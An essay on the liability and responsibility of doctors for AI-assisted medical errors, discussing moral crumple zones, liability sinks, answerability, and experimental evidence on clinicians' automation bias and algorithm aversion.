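Critics of the control argument often compare doctors to pilots. Medical Economics' *Are physicians responsible for AI errors?* (2025) quotes Christopher Myers, co-author of a paper on assistive AI and physicians' liability, as saying that expecting physicians to understand and apply AI perfectly on their own is like expecting pilots to design their aircraft while flying it. His comparison exaggerates, since nobody asks doctors to build the software. A closer comparison is with a pilot who has to take over when the automation fails.

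In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) examined how the press and official inquiries explained accidents of this kind. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In a "moral crumple zone", the nearest human operator takes the blame for a failure they had limited control over, which protects the technology's reputation.

Her first case is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. A relief valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. The operators thought too much water was flowing and shut off the emergency pumps. Early news reports blamed human error. But the control room had no direct gauge for the water level in the steam generator, so the operators had to infer it from another tank, which stayed full throughout. Managers had also known for weeks about the clogged pipe that set off the accident and chosen to keep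 the reactor running.

The second is the loss of Air France Flight 447 in 2009, which killed all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the airspeed sensors and the autopilot stopped working. The pilots had to take over, and they raised the nose until the plane stalled. The angle became so extreme that the computer rejected the reading and the stall warning stopped. Whenever a pilot correctly lowered the nose, the reading became valid again and the warning returned. American news coverage focused on the pilots' confusion, although Airbus already knew about the icing problem and had begun replacing the sensors on other planes.

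Elish points out that aviation rules count an autopilot as working correctly as long as it gives the pilot a specified time to take over. If the handover then goes wrong, only the pilot can have failed. Similarly, clot-detection software has worked to specification if its misses stay within the disclosed rate, so when a miss harms a patient, the doctor seems to be the only one who failed.

Operators do not always take the blame. In the 1980s the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, gave patients massive overdoses in six known accidents. The machine wrongly indicated to technicians that it had delivered no dose, so they repeated it. The press blamed the computer. Elish suggests this was because months of inquiry had already found the manufacturer at fault by the time the public heard of the accidents, and because the technicians could learn of the malfunction only from patients who felt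 pain.

The emergency doctor's position lies between these cases. Like the technicians, the doctor received a false report from a machine, but unlike them, the doctor could have checked it, because the images were available and a radiologist was on call. The Air France pilots had under five minutes, with alarms sounding, while an emergency doctor will usually have longer to make a phone call. It would therefore be fair to blame the doctor for not calling, but unfair to blame only the doctor if the hospital had encouraged staff to discharge patients on the basis of the software's report. Elish's concept helps to identify misplaced blame but cannot show that a particular operator was blameless. She also limits her claim to cultural perceptions of blame, mainly in America, and does not address legal liability.

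Lawton, Morgan and colleagues (2024), in *Clinicians risk becoming 'liability sinks' for artificial intelligence*, extend the idea to law. Just as a heat sink draws unwanted heat away from a machine, a clinician can absorb liability for the consequences of an AI recommendation they had little part in producing. They think the usual design of decision support makes this likely. The software makes a recommendation, and the clinician either accepts it or replaces it with their own decision, acting as a "sense-check" on the machine. Deciding before consulting the software helps only when its recommendation matches the clinician's decision. Otherwise, the clinician faces the same dilemma.

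Lawton and colleagues argue that an injured patient will usually find it cheaper and easier to prove a clinician's negligence than a defect in software. The clinician's employer can also afford to pay. This prediction is based on the structure of the law in England and Wales, not on a count of decided claims. The term "liability sink" is slightly misleading, because an employed doctor often bears the finding of fault and the distress while the employer pays. Lawton and colleagues note that clinicians involved in harmful errors can suffer depression, anxiety and post-traumatic stress, even when the organisation was at fault. Lawton, who leads on clinical AI at an English hospital trust, declared an interest as "a potential liability sink".

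### Knowledge of the patient

1. AI advice may be wrong for a particular patient because of facts that the software does not have.
2. The treating doctor knows those facts or can find them out.
3. Whoever has the knowledge to prevent an error should be responsible for preventing it.
4. Therefore, the treating doctor should be responsible for errors in AI-assisted decisions.

Lawton and colleagues give an example that supports the first two premises. Software that works from coded records recommends that a patient with diabetes start insulin. After talking to the patient about their circumstances and wishes, the clinician may decide against it. In *Beyond Algorithmic Oversight*, Omeljančiuk, Peičius and colleagues (2026) make a more general case, using three questions from the medical ethicist Edmund Pellegrino: what can be wrong, what can be done, and what should be done for this patient.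 They accept that AI can help with the first two, but argue that the third requires combining the evidence with the patient's values, which only a clinician can do.

But many errors have nothing to do with the patient's values, and for these the third premise supports holding someone else responsible. Lawton and colleagues' diabetes software, for example, might be less accurate for patients from some ethnic backgrounds. The clinician may not know what data the developer trained it on, and talking to the patient would not reveal the problem. Scholars of law and economics argue that liability should fall on the "cheapest avoider", the party who could have prevented the harm at the lowest cost. For a flaw like this, that is probably the developer.

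Suppose that one in seventy of the missed-clot software's negative readings is wrong, as in the earlier example, and that a doctor receives one negative reading per shift. The software would miss a clot about once in seventy shifts, and the doctor might never hear of it if the patient went to another hospital. If a software update doubled the error rate, the doctor could work for many months without noticing. A developer or hospital that compared a few thousand readings with the radiologists' final reports would find out much sooner.

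The American AMA's principle on liability is a version of the cheapest-avoider argument. A policy summary from the American AMA (2019) lists the means of preventing harm as "design, development, validation and implementation", and the first three normally come before the treating doctor sees any output. At least one developer accepts liability. *Why health care AI can’t replace medicine’s human component*, by Robeznieks, quotes Michael Abramoff, the founder of a company whose software detects diabetic eye disease without a specialist's review, as saying that the creator of an AI that claims to do a specialist's work has "to assume liability". Accepting liability may also help sell such a product, since the primary care doctors who use it cannot check the result.

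The best reply to the cheapest-avoider objection is to identify the cheapest avoider of each error separately. The developer can most cheaply prevent a flaw that affects a whole group of patients. The doctor can most cheaply prevent a treatment that the patient's own history rules out. The cheapest avoider of the missed clot may be neither of them. Software will always miss some clots, and removing the last few misses could take years of research, while waiting for the radiologist, who has to read the scan anyway, takes an hour or two. The emergency doctor could have waited, but the hospital could have made everyone wait with a single rule, so it is a good candidate for the cheapest avoider.

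*The promise and perils of AI in medicine* similarly holds the designer responsible for the AI's design and performance, and the treating physician responsible for acting on its output. *Auditable Clinical Support with Decision Agents* (2026) also ties accountability to what each party can know and control. The knowledge argument therefore gives the doctor a share of the responsibility, the size of which depends on the kind of error.

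### Someone who must answer

1. A patient harmed by a medical decision is entitled to an explanation from someone who must give one and who can face consequences if it is inadequate.
2. Software cannot owe an explanation or face consequences, and licensing boards have no power over its developers.
3. The treating doctor made the decision, and a board can question and discipline the doctor.
4. Therefore, the treating doctor must answer for the decision.

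Philosophers have debated since 2004 whether AI leaves nobody responsible. That year, Andreas Matthias argued that machines which change their own rules during use create a "responsibility gap", because neither the developer nor the user knows or controls enough to be responsible, and the machine cannot be responsible either. Giubilini (2025), in *It Is Not About AI, It’s About Humans*, thinks the dispute depends on what "responsible" means. He distinguishes blame from answerability, the obligation to explain oneself.

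He takes his test for answerability from the philosopher Maximilian Kiener. People are answerable for a harm if they caused or helped cause it and had an obligation to prevent it, even if they did nothing wrong. A lorry driver who hits a child through no fault of his own owes the family an account of what happened, because drivers have a duty to guard against hitting people. Someone who opens a door and breaks a vase behind it owes no account, because nobody has a duty to guard against hidden vases. Doctors are like the lorry driver because their job includes preventing harm to patients. A doctor who relied on a wrong AI diagnosis is therefore answerable for the result, however opaque the software is.

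A doctor can have to answer for a decision without being at fault. In Giubilini's example, the doctor might satisfy a board by showing that the software diagnosed the condition more accurately than she could have. He also reports an objection from Lang and colleagues that this argument assumes what it needs to prove. The software may outperform the doctor and still not be good enough, in which case the patient was perhaps owed more time or better tests. If so, the health system has to answer for not providing them.

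*Limits of trust in medical AI* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion by considering trust. A clinician who knows that a patient is relying on them acquires an obligation to that patient. Software cannot acquire such an obligation, so trusting it makes "seemingly anyone but the AI system" responsible.

One argument against holding the treating doctor responsible is that blaming them does not make the next patient safer. A board can ask the emergency doctor why they trusted the reading, and can caution or suspend them, but the doctor on the next shift will use the same software under the same hospital rules. Lawton and colleagues add that clinicians normally learn from a harmful error. They suggest that if nobody can tell why the AI went wrong, the only lesson will be to distrust it or stop using it.

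Defenders of answerability can reply that asking doctors to explain their decisions need not mean looking for someone to blame. A doctor who explains why they didn't call the radiologist might reveal that the radiologist never answers at night. Better records would help. *Auditable Clinical Support with Decision Agents* describes Decision2Care, an AI system that records the evidence available at each stage and the probability it gave to each option. Reviewers could use these records to trace a missed diagnosis step by step, as hospitals do in their regular conferences on deaths and complications. The developers have tested the system only on past cases, so nobody yet knows how clinicians would use the records.

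But this kind of inquiry needs answers from others besides the doctor. Kiener's two conditions also apply to a hospital that set an unsafe discharge rule, and to a developer that knew of a flaw and did not disclose it. *Beyond diagnostic accuracy*, a 2026 review of AI in gastroenterology, places ultimate responsibility on health professionals and on the institutions that deploy the AI. The argument is a strong case for professional responsibility, since a patient should be able to get an explanation from the doctor who treated them. It does little to settle liability, because a doctor can owe a patient an explanation without owing compensation.

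### The incentive to check

1. People take more care when they answer for the result.
2. Doctors who take more care in reviewing AI output catch more of its errors.
3. Catching those errors protects patients.
4. Therefore, doctors should answer for AI-assisted decisions.

*Data over dialogue* (2025) predicts that some clinicians will otherwise use AI as a "moral buffer", deferring to it against their own judgement to escape blame if the patient comes to harm. If a doctor could end any inquiry by saying that the software had advised the decision, agreeing with the software would always be the safest choice for the doctor.

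However, the threat of liability may make doctors cautious in ways that protect them and not their patients. According to Mondaq, Medical Protection, which protects doctors and other health professionals, fears that clinicians could face a negligence claim whether they reject good AI advice or follow bad advice. A doctor in that position might order extra scans just to have something on file. Lawton and colleagues expect many clinicians to turn the software off, which would harm patients if the software catches clots that doctors miss. Omeljančiuk and colleagues, who otherwise defend clinical judgement, say that declining without justification to use a tool proven to reduce error would itself be a failure of professional responsibility.

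The second premise also assumes that doctors can pay closer attention when they have a reason to. Incentives affect choices, but a doctor whose attention has drifted during a long run of correct readings has not chosen to let it drift. The next section covers experiments on how much motivation helps.

"Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best in Medical Care?", an essay published in JAMA in August 2026 and co-written by the former White House health adviser Zeke Emanuel, disputes the third premise. According to Axios, it argues that AI rivals or outperforms doctors in five cognitive tasks, including diagnosis and prescribing, and that keeping humans in the loop may make outcomes worse. A reviewer can replace a correct output with a wrong one. The essay forecasts that superior autonomous AI will probably be ready for some workflows by 2030, according to Medical Economics'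 *Physicians have 5 responsibilities that AI will not replace* (2026). It therefore challenges the long-term case for making doctors check everything more than it excuses a doctor who skipped a check today.

The incentive argument still holds in a narrower form. Responsibility can influence what doctors do deliberately and in advance, such as learning a tool's limits or making a habit of opening the images before they discharge a patient, but it has less influence on lapses they do not notice. By the same reasoning, hospitals and developers should also bear some of the cost, because a hospital that pays nothing for missed clots has little reason to give its doctors time to look for them.

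### Are the associations protecting their members?

Both associations represent doctors, and a rule that a doctor must make the final decision also protects doctors' work, income and status. Sceptics who suspect self-interest can find some support in the American AMA's recent documents. Its August 2026 framework, *The Physician's Role in the Digital and AI Era of Medicine*, has the subtitle "An Enduring Scope of Practice". Scope of practice means the services that a profession may legally perform, and it is the usual subject of disputes between doctors and other health professions. The American AMA presents the framework as a foundation for policy and payment, and looks forward to a "physician-led future of care".

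The association wrote it with the Digital Medicine Society (DiMe). The first objective on the agenda for the meeting behind it, DiMe's *Defining the Role of the Physician in the Digital and AI Era*, was to set out the "enduring, non-delegable responsibilities of physicians". The organisers had assumed that some responsibilities could not be delegated before anyone discussed whether AI might take them over. When Axios asked the association's chief executive, John Whyte, about the JAMA essay, he defended the doctor's role by questioning whether "simply performing a diagnostic test" was the practice of medicine at all, but he did not answer the claim about outcomes.

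TechTarget reported that in its 2023 principles the American AMA planned to advocate that physicians' liability for using AI be "limited". According to the 2019 policy summary, the association also opposes making physicians pay to acquire and maintain AI without sufficient payment in return. Together with the association's later policies, these positions would give doctors the final say while leaving much of the liability and expense to others. Under the control argument, however, doctors are responsible because they have the final say.

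The association's requests can serve its members and still be sound. Some of them, such as those on hospital mandates and hidden flaws, follow from the cheapest-avoider principle. Its November 2026 request for legal protection for doctors who reject AI advice fits that principle least well. If the protection covered a doctor who dismissed a correct warning for no good reason, it would shield the person who could most easily have prevented the harm. Members' interests explain such a request better than the association's own principle does.

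Developers also benefit from the rule that a doctor decides. Lawton and colleagues point out that developers can bring a product to market faster and more cheaply if they present it as support for clinicians rather than as a diagnostic tool. The rule also puts a clinician between the developer and the patient, and the patient can sue the clinician more easily. Developers may therefore be content for doctors to insist on the final say.

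### When the control argument holds

Of the four arguments, only control depends mainly on the circumstances of the particular decision. It holds when the doctor could have reached a better decision by means available at the time. That requires four things:

- **Warning.** The doctor knows, or could easily have found out, how often the tool is wrong and for which patients.
- **An independent check.** The doctor can assess the case without the tool, or can reach someone who can.
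- **Time.** The doctor can make that check before the patient has to be treated or sent home.
- **Freedom to refuse.** The doctor can depart from the advice without breaking a hospital rule or risking a penalty.

Omeljančiuk and colleagues propose normative requirements for "meaningful human control" that overlap with this list. These include priority for clinical judgement, a ban on forced automation, and outputs that a clinician can trace and explain. The last requirement may be too strict, because a doctor who can phone a radiologist does not need to know how the software works.

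Better design could make the conditions easier to meet. Lawton and colleagues prefer software that predicts the effects of each treatment or highlights the most relevant data and leaves the recommendation to the clinician and patient. They expect clinicians to accept liability more readily for a decision in which they have "genuine understanding and agency".

The second condition may become harder to meet as doctors lose practice. In *Responsibility Beyond the Black Box*, a reply to Giubilini, the medical student Große (2026) recalls a supervising cardiologist telling her that her generation might be among the last to learn properly how to listen to a heart with a stethoscope, because AI would increasingly do it. A doctor who never learned the skill could still refuse the software's opinion, but would need a colleague who had learned it. For this reason, the American AMA asks the profession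 in its August framework to preserve independent clinical expertise.

When one of the conditions fails, some of the responsibility should pass to whoever caused the failure. If the developer concealed that the software misses small clots, the emergency doctor had no warning. If the hospital left the department without a radiologist overnight and required doctors to act on the software's reading, the doctor had no one to check the reading and was not free to reject it. Doctors can also cause the failure themselves. A family doctor who buys a diagnostic tool that nobody in the practice can check has given up control in advance and remains responsible for that choice.

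In the missed-clot case as first described, a radiologist was on call and no rule required the doctor to discharge the patient. If the product information included the error rate and the doctor had time to phone the radiologist, all four conditions were met, and the doctor had enough control to be responsible for sending the patient home.

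## Automation bias: what it is and what experiments have found

In the missed-clot case, the emergency doctor could have phoned the radiologist but didn't. The doctor may have considered calling and decided it was not worth the wait, or may have stopped thinking about clots after reading "no pulmonary embolism" on the screen. The second possibility would be automation bias, which psychologists have studied since the 1990s. Experiments show that doctors do much worse with wrong advice from software than with correct advice. Fewer experiments show how the same doctors would have done with no advice. Some researchers have also found the opposite problem, in which doctors give too little weight to correct advice from software.

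### What counts as automation bias

Mosier and colleagues defined automation bias as using automated cues as "a heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". *Michael is better than Mehmet*, a paper on hiring software, quotes this definition. It covers a doctor who relies on the software and never opens the images, which is a failure to seek information. It also covers a doctor who notices something odd in an artery but dismisses it because the software found nothing, which is a failure to process information.

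The bias can lead people to act on wrong automated advice (a commission error) or to miss a problem because the system did not flag it (an omission error). The emergency doctor's discharge was a commission error because the doctor acted on an explicit reading. If the hospital had used triage software and it had raised no alert, the same discharge would have been an omission error. Some definitions are narrower. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* counts a commission error only when clinicians follow wrong advice despite having information that contradicts it. By that standard, it would matter whether the patient's symptoms and test results still pointed to a clot after the software's reading.

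Complacency, a failure to monitor a system that usually works, can also cause either error. *Toward fairness in artificial intelligence for medical image analysis* describes how fatigue, complex cases and competing tasks make complacency worse, and how it can leave people unprepared to take over. Complacency overlaps with automation bias, especially in omission errors, but it can occur without any recommendation. For example, a radiologist who hasn't noticed that the clot software has been offline since the morning is complacent, even though the software is giving no advice.

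*The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an article from Columbia University's biomedical informatics department, describes research in which clinicians deferred more to an AI suggestion when they saw it before forming their own judgement. One of the researchers calls this a form of automation bias, but it could equally be anchoring, which is the pull of whichever opinion comes first, whether from software, a colleague or oneself. To separate the two, researchers would have to show some clinicians the same suggestion under a colleague's name.

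Loss of skill develops more slowly than automation bias and shows when doctors have to work without the software. Lack of knowledge differs from both. An emergency doctor who never learned to read a chest CT would miss the clot with or without the software, so automation bias cannot explain the failure to see it. It could still explain why the doctor didn't phone the radiologist, because the definition of automation bias includes seeking information.

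Following advice that turns out to be wrong is not always a bias, either. Suppose the software is right more often than the doctor about a certain kind of scan, and nothing suggests that today's scan is unusual. If nobody better is available to ask, accepting the software's reading gives the patient the best chance, even though it will sometimes be wrong.

### How researchers measure it

A complete experiment has doctors judge cases with correct advice, with wrong advice and with none. The harm from wrong advice is the doctors' accuracy with no advice minus their accuracy with wrong advice, on the same or equally difficult cases. The benefit of correct advice is their accuracy with correct advice minus their accuracy with none. Some studies report only the gap between correct and wrong advice, which adds the harm and the benefit together. Two invented groups of doctors show why this can mislead:

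| Accuracy | Correct advice | No advice | Wrong advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 85% | 70% | 40% |
| Group B | 85% | 40% | 40% |

Both groups have a gap of 45 percentage points. In group A, wrong advice lowers accuracy by 30 points because it turns many right answers into wrong ones. In group B, wrong advice doesn't lower accuracy. Those doctors would have got most of the cases wrong anyway, and the whole gap comes from the help that correct advice gave them. Only the middle column shows this difference between the groups.

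Researchers can test the same clinicians under every condition or randomise them into groups. Using the same clinicians removes differences in ability, but people remember cases. Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand (2024), in *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence*, therefore left six weeks between a reading of mammograms without AI and a second reading with it. Randomised groups avoid the memory problem but need more doctors, because one group may be more able by chance. *Effects of a Differential Diagnosis List of Artificial Intelligence on Differential Diagnoses* describes a Japanese trial that randomised 22 physicians to read 16 written cases with or without a list of ten possible diagnoses from an AI system. The list contained the right diagnosis in half of the cases, so the trial covers all three conditions: no list, a list with the right diagnosis, and a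 list without it. With only 11 doctors in each group, the trial could reliably detect only a large effect.

*The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a simulation of breast imaging, counted a trainee's answer as automation bias if it matched the AI's wrong suggestion. Some trainees might have given the same wrong answer without the AI, so this rule may overcount automation bias.

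A doctor may change an answer to match the AI without being biased. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, trainee radiologists explained why they had changed their rating of a mammogram after seeing the AI's output. Some said the AI had pointed out a finding they had overlooked, and others said they trusted it more than their own first judgement. These reasons were about equally common. When trainees changed only their confidence, the main reason was greater trust in the AI.

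Two rates are especially useful for assessing how doctors review AI output. The catch rate is the share of wrong AI outputs that the doctor corrects. The wrong-override rate is the share of correct AI outputs that the doctor changes to something wrong. Neither rate means much without the other, because a doctor who accepts every output has a perfect wrong-override rate of zero but also a catch rate of zero.

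### Origins in aviation and early medical software

Researchers first described automation bias in aviation and later documented it in clinical decision support, according to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a critical review of AI and clinical reasoning. Skitka and colleagues, quoted in *Black Box Warning*, concluded that automated cues seem to make people less likely to "put forth the cognitive effort to seek out other diagnostic information".

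Flight-simulator studies also tested whether motivation reduces automation bias, which bears on the argument that responsibility gives doctors an incentive to check. According to *Check the box!*, a paper on software for selecting job applicants, the bias fell when researchers made participants responsible for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions. Participants also did better if researchers had told them about the bias and encouraged them to verify the system. But crews were as prone to the bias as people working alone.

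The incentive argument therefore has some experimental support, but it comes from people who were told just before a short session that they would have to account for their results. Doctors are responsible for their decisions on every shift, and the constant threat of being held to account may not focus their attention as well as a fresh reminder. The result for crews also suggests a problem for hospitals, since an emergency doctor and a radiologist may not be two independent checks if both see the software's reading before they look at the scan.

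Automation bias in medicine predates the current generation of AI. Electrocardiograph machines have long printed a suggested diagnosis beside the heart trace. *Black Box Warning* cites a study of traces that the computer had wrongly labelled as atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. Clinicians accepted the wrong label in a quarter of the cases, and a tenth of the cases led to unnecessary treatment with heart-rhythm drugs and blood thinners. Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues (2017), in *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, studied the same problem in software that warns of dangerous prescriptions. Several studies had also shown that computer-aided detection, the older software that marks suspicious spots on mammograms, could make radiologists less accurate, according to *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023), a press release from the Radiological Society of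 North America.

Goddard and colleagues reviewed the early research, 74 studies from health care and other fields, in their 2012 systematic review *Automation bias*. They found that decision support usually improved performance overall but introduced new errors, and that workload, time pressure and trust in the system all affected how often people followed wrong advice. The review is now mainly of historical interest because the software it covered was far less capable than today's and could not write a fluent argument for its conclusions. *Augmentation or erosion?* suggests that fluent, assured language could make automation bias more likely, but found no study that tested this directly.

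### Wrong suggestions on medical images

*Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023) reports the best-known experiment with radiologists. In it, 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a breast image is. The researchers chose a category for each image and presented it as an AI system's suggestion. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

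When the suggestion was correct, all the groups chose the right category about 80% of the time. When it was wrong, inexperienced readers were right only 19.8% of the time and very experienced readers 45.5%. The same results can be restated as catch rates and wrong-override rates:

| Readers | Number | Catch rate | Wrong-override rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 11 | 19.8% | 20.3% |
| Moderately experienced | 11 | 24.8% | 18.7% |
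| Very experienced | 5 | 45.5% | 17.7% |

The last column shows that the radiologists changed nearly one in five correct suggestions to something wrong, so they did not simply believe whatever the computer said. This result has had less attention than the drop in accuracy. A reader who copied every suggestion in the second set would have scored 70%. If the reported rates hold for that set, the inexperienced readers scored about 62% and the very experienced about 71%. Long experience mostly helped readers spot wrong suggestions, and made little difference to how often they rejected correct ones.

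Dratsch and colleagues report no readings made without a suggestion, so their figures do not separate how much wrong advice harmed accuracy from how much correct advice helped. Still, radiologists working alone would be very unlikely to put only a fifth of mammograms in the right category. The direction of the errors also suggests that the readers were following the system. When it suggested a category that was too high, inexperienced readers scored 4.0 on the study's measure of bias, against 1.2 for very experienced readers. The very experienced group had only five people, so the size of its advantage is uncertain.

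A smaller study did include a comparison without AI. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* (2025), nine readers looked for aneurysms, which are bulges in an artery, on 20 brain scans both with and without AI. On some scans the AI marked an aneurysm that was not there. Inexperienced readers rated these scans as unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings without AI, but in 7 of 30 with the false mark. For moderately experienced readers the number fell from 18 to 14, and for very experienced readers it stayed at 19.

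The very experienced readers had some suspicion of an aneurysm in 11 of 30 readings with the false mark, but they were just as suspicious without AI. Without that baseline, their suspicion would have looked like automation bias. The study makes it likely that false marks mislead beginners more than experts, but it doesn't prove that experts are immune. Each group gave only 30 readings under each condition, and the most experienced readers in Dratsch's study did badly.

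The emergency doctor in the missed-clot case faced the opposite error, a false all-clear, which radiologists may handle less well than a false alarm. Diagnostic Imaging (2026) reported that Taib and colleagues tracked radiologists' eyes and found that false AI suggestions changed where they looked, while correct ones did not. When the AI wrongly marked a finding, the radiologists spent less time on it but still usually recognised that nothing was wrong. A wrong all-clear, which gives radiologists no mark to check, was riskier because it could reduce their normal search of the image.

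Studies of other kinds of medical image have found similar effects. According to *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting*, clinicians reading chest X-rays, including experts, followed wrong AI advice even after researchers had told them that the system was unreliable. In pathology, where doctors examine tissue under a microscope, an AI assistant improved readers' overall performance but led them to follow wrong suggestions on hard cases. Experiments that report only the errors leave out this benefit. The same tool can improve a group of doctors' average performance and still cause mistakes that they would not have made without it.

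### Wrong suggestions in written cases

In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, Jabbour and colleagues (2023) tested the common proposal that software should show its reasoning so that doctors can catch its mistakes. They gave 457 American hospital clinicians short case histories and chest X-rays of patients whose lungs were failing, and asked them to judge whether the cause was pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease. Each clinician saw two cases without AI, three with predictions from a standard model and three with predictions from a deliberately biased model. One version of the biased model, for example, predicted pneumonia in patients aged 80 or over.

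Without AI, the clinicians were right 73.0% of the time. The standard model raised their accuracy by 2.9 percentage points, and the biased model lowered it by 11.3 points. Because the study has a baseline, the second figure directly measures harm.

The researchers also randomly assigned about half of the clinicians to see explanations, which highlighted the parts of the X-ray behind each prediction. When the model was biased, the highlighted areas often had nothing to do with the disease, which gave attentive clinicians a clue that something was wrong. Accuracy still fell by 9.1 points among clinicians shown explanations. This was a slightly smaller drop than without them, but chance could account for the difference. The experiment was an online survey using existing patient records, so the clinicians could not examine the patients or order more tests.

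Explanations also added little to correct advice in another study. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a literature review, describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons read brain scans. Their accuracy was 82.5% without AI, 87.7% with its prediction and 88.5% when they also saw which parts of the image had influenced the prediction. The difference between the last two figures was not statistically significant.

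A more recent trial, Qazi and colleagues' *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025), tested chatbot advice on 44 physicians in Pakistan. All had completed a 20-hour course on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o alongside the usual reference sources. Half of the physicians received the recommendations unaltered. For the other half, the researchers inserted errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases.

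Three doctors marked the diagnoses and the reasoning without knowing which group each answer came from. The physicians given error-free advice scored 84.9% on average, and those given some wrong advice scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). For the leading diagnosis alone, the figures were 90.5% and 76.1%.

These averages cover all six cases, but only three contained an error. If the two groups did equally well on the other three, the unadjusted loss on the altered cases was about 23 points. Using the chatbot was optional, and about 70% of the physicians in both groups consulted it, according to NEJM Clinician's summary of the trial. The effect on those who read the wrong advice was therefore probably larger.

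But the control group also had AI advice, and the trial's entry in a public registry, *Trust or Verify?*, describes the same two-group design. The trial therefore shows that physicians did worse with flawed advice than with good advice, even after 20 hours of training, but not that they did worse than they would have done without AI.

Doctors given flawed advice may even have done better than they would have without AI. Qazi's group ran a separate trial with 58 trained physicians that did include a group without AI. LUMS, the Pakistani university where Qazi works, reports that those who used GPT-4o scored 71% and those who used conventional online resources scored 43%. That 43% can't fairly be compared with the 73.3% for flawed advice, because the trials had different participants and may have had cases of different difficulty. But the separate trial does show how much the answer could depend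 on the no-AI group that the flawed-advice trial lacked.

There is little comparable evidence for emergency doctors. *Large language models in emergency medicine education* finds that the specialty's warnings about accepting AI output prematurely come from viewpoint articles and surveys. Studies of AI passing emergency medicine examinations test the software's knowledge, so they do not show what doctors do with its answers. Applying the results above to the missed-clot case therefore means assuming that emergency doctors behave like radiologists, hospital physicians or general doctors.

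### Doctors who gain little from good advice

Correct advice often helps less than it should. In *Developing, Purchasing, Implementing and Monitoring AI Tools in Radiology*, five radiology societies call the rejection of information from software "algorithmic aversion" and treat it as the opposite of automation bias. Algorithmic aversion can harm patients as much as automation bias does when it leads a doctor to dismiss a correct warning.

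The most often cited result comes from Goh, Gallo and colleagues' *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (2024). At the end of 2023 they randomised 50 American physicians to diagnose up to six difficult cases in an hour, using either GPT-4 and their usual reference sources or those sources alone. The cases came from real patients and had never been made public, so the answers could not have been in the model's training data. Markers scored the physicians' reasoning as well as their final diagnoses.

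The median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it. The estimated benefit was 2 percentage points, with a confidence interval from a 4-point loss to an 8-point gain, so the trial does not rule out a useful effect. GPT-4 alone had a median score of 92% on the same cases. All the physicians in the GPT-4 group whose records survived had used it, but the group still scored far lower than GPT-4 did alone.

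Goh and colleagues suggest that the physicians may have received worse answers from GPT-4 because they wrote their own instructions without training, while the researchers had carefully developed theirs. The trial therefore doesn't establish that the physicians received excellent advice and ignored it. Goh and colleagues also warn against treating the result as a case for letting AI diagnose by itself, because clinicians had already examined the patients and selected the relevant facts for the six case summaries.

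Later trials have been more encouraging. In *Large Language Model Influence on Management Reasoning*, 92 physicians answered questions about what to do next for a patient, and those with GPT-4 scored higher than those without. In the Pakistani trial with 58 physicians, the gain was 28 points. AI alone still outscored the physicians who used it, but the physicians did better in 31% of cases, which according to LUMS involved warning signs and contextual factors. The difficulty for physicians was recognising when their judgment could improve on the AI's.

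Agarwal and colleagues (2023) give more direct evidence that doctors discount AI. They studied how professional radiologists combine their own information with an AI system's predictions. According to *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026), an economics paper that re-analyses their data, the predictions did not improve the radiologists' performance on average. The radiologists showed "automation neglect", meaning they gave the AI's predictions too little weight.

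A rule for revising odds shows what too little weight means. Suppose a radiologist thinks there is a 20% chance of disease, which is odds of 1 to 4. The AI then reports a finding that is nine times as likely in patients with the disease as in patients without it. If that finding is independent of the radiologist's own evidence, the odds should become 9 to 4, a chance of about 69%. In general:

new odds = old odds × (strength of the AI's evidence)^*w*

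Here the strength of the evidence is 9, and *w* is the weight that the radiologist gives it. A weight of 1 means giving the AI's finding full credit, and a weight of 0 means ignoring it. With a weight of one half, the radiologist multiplies the odds by 3 instead of 9 and arrives at a chance of only 43%. The finding does deserve less than full weight if the radiologist and the AI are relying on the same shadow in the same image, because the radiologist has already counted some of that evidence.

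A doctor who never opens the images can show automation bias even while giving the software's reading the weight it deserves, because the doctor's own evidence is missing from the odds they started with. This also explains how the same profession can both underuse software and rely on it too heavily. Radiologists who examine a scan carefully may cling too firmly to their own view, while a hurried doctor who hasn't formed a view accepts whatever the software reports.

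If doctors often discount good advice, that may be a reason to let AI decide without them. According to Medical Economics, the JAMA essay on autonomous AI claims that where AI alone consistently does better than humans alone, it also does better than the two together. Goh's result fits that claim, but the Pakistani physicians beat the AI in 31% of cases, which is a reason for caution. Software can do better on average while a substantial minority of patients would be better off with the doctor's answer.

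### What planted errors can show about practice

Researchers plant errors in the software's advice because real errors are uncommon and it is often hard to establish afterwards whether the doctor or the software was right. If the groups in a randomised trial differ only in the advice they receive, any difference in their results beyond chance must be due to that advice. Such trials are strong evidence that wrong software can mislead competent doctors, but for several reasons they are poor evidence of how often this happens in a hospital.

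Experiments can expose doctors to more software errors than they may see in practice. The software was wrong in 12 of 40 cases in Dratsch's main set and in half of the cases for Qazi's treatment group. In the earlier example of clot software, about one in seventy negative readings was wrong. Doctors who see frequent errors may become suspicious and catch more of them than they would at work. After hundreds of correct readings, doctors may miss the next wrong one. The mix of patients is artificial too. Half of the mammograms that Al-Bazzaz and colleagues selected came from women with cancer, whereas nearly all women who attend screening are healthy.

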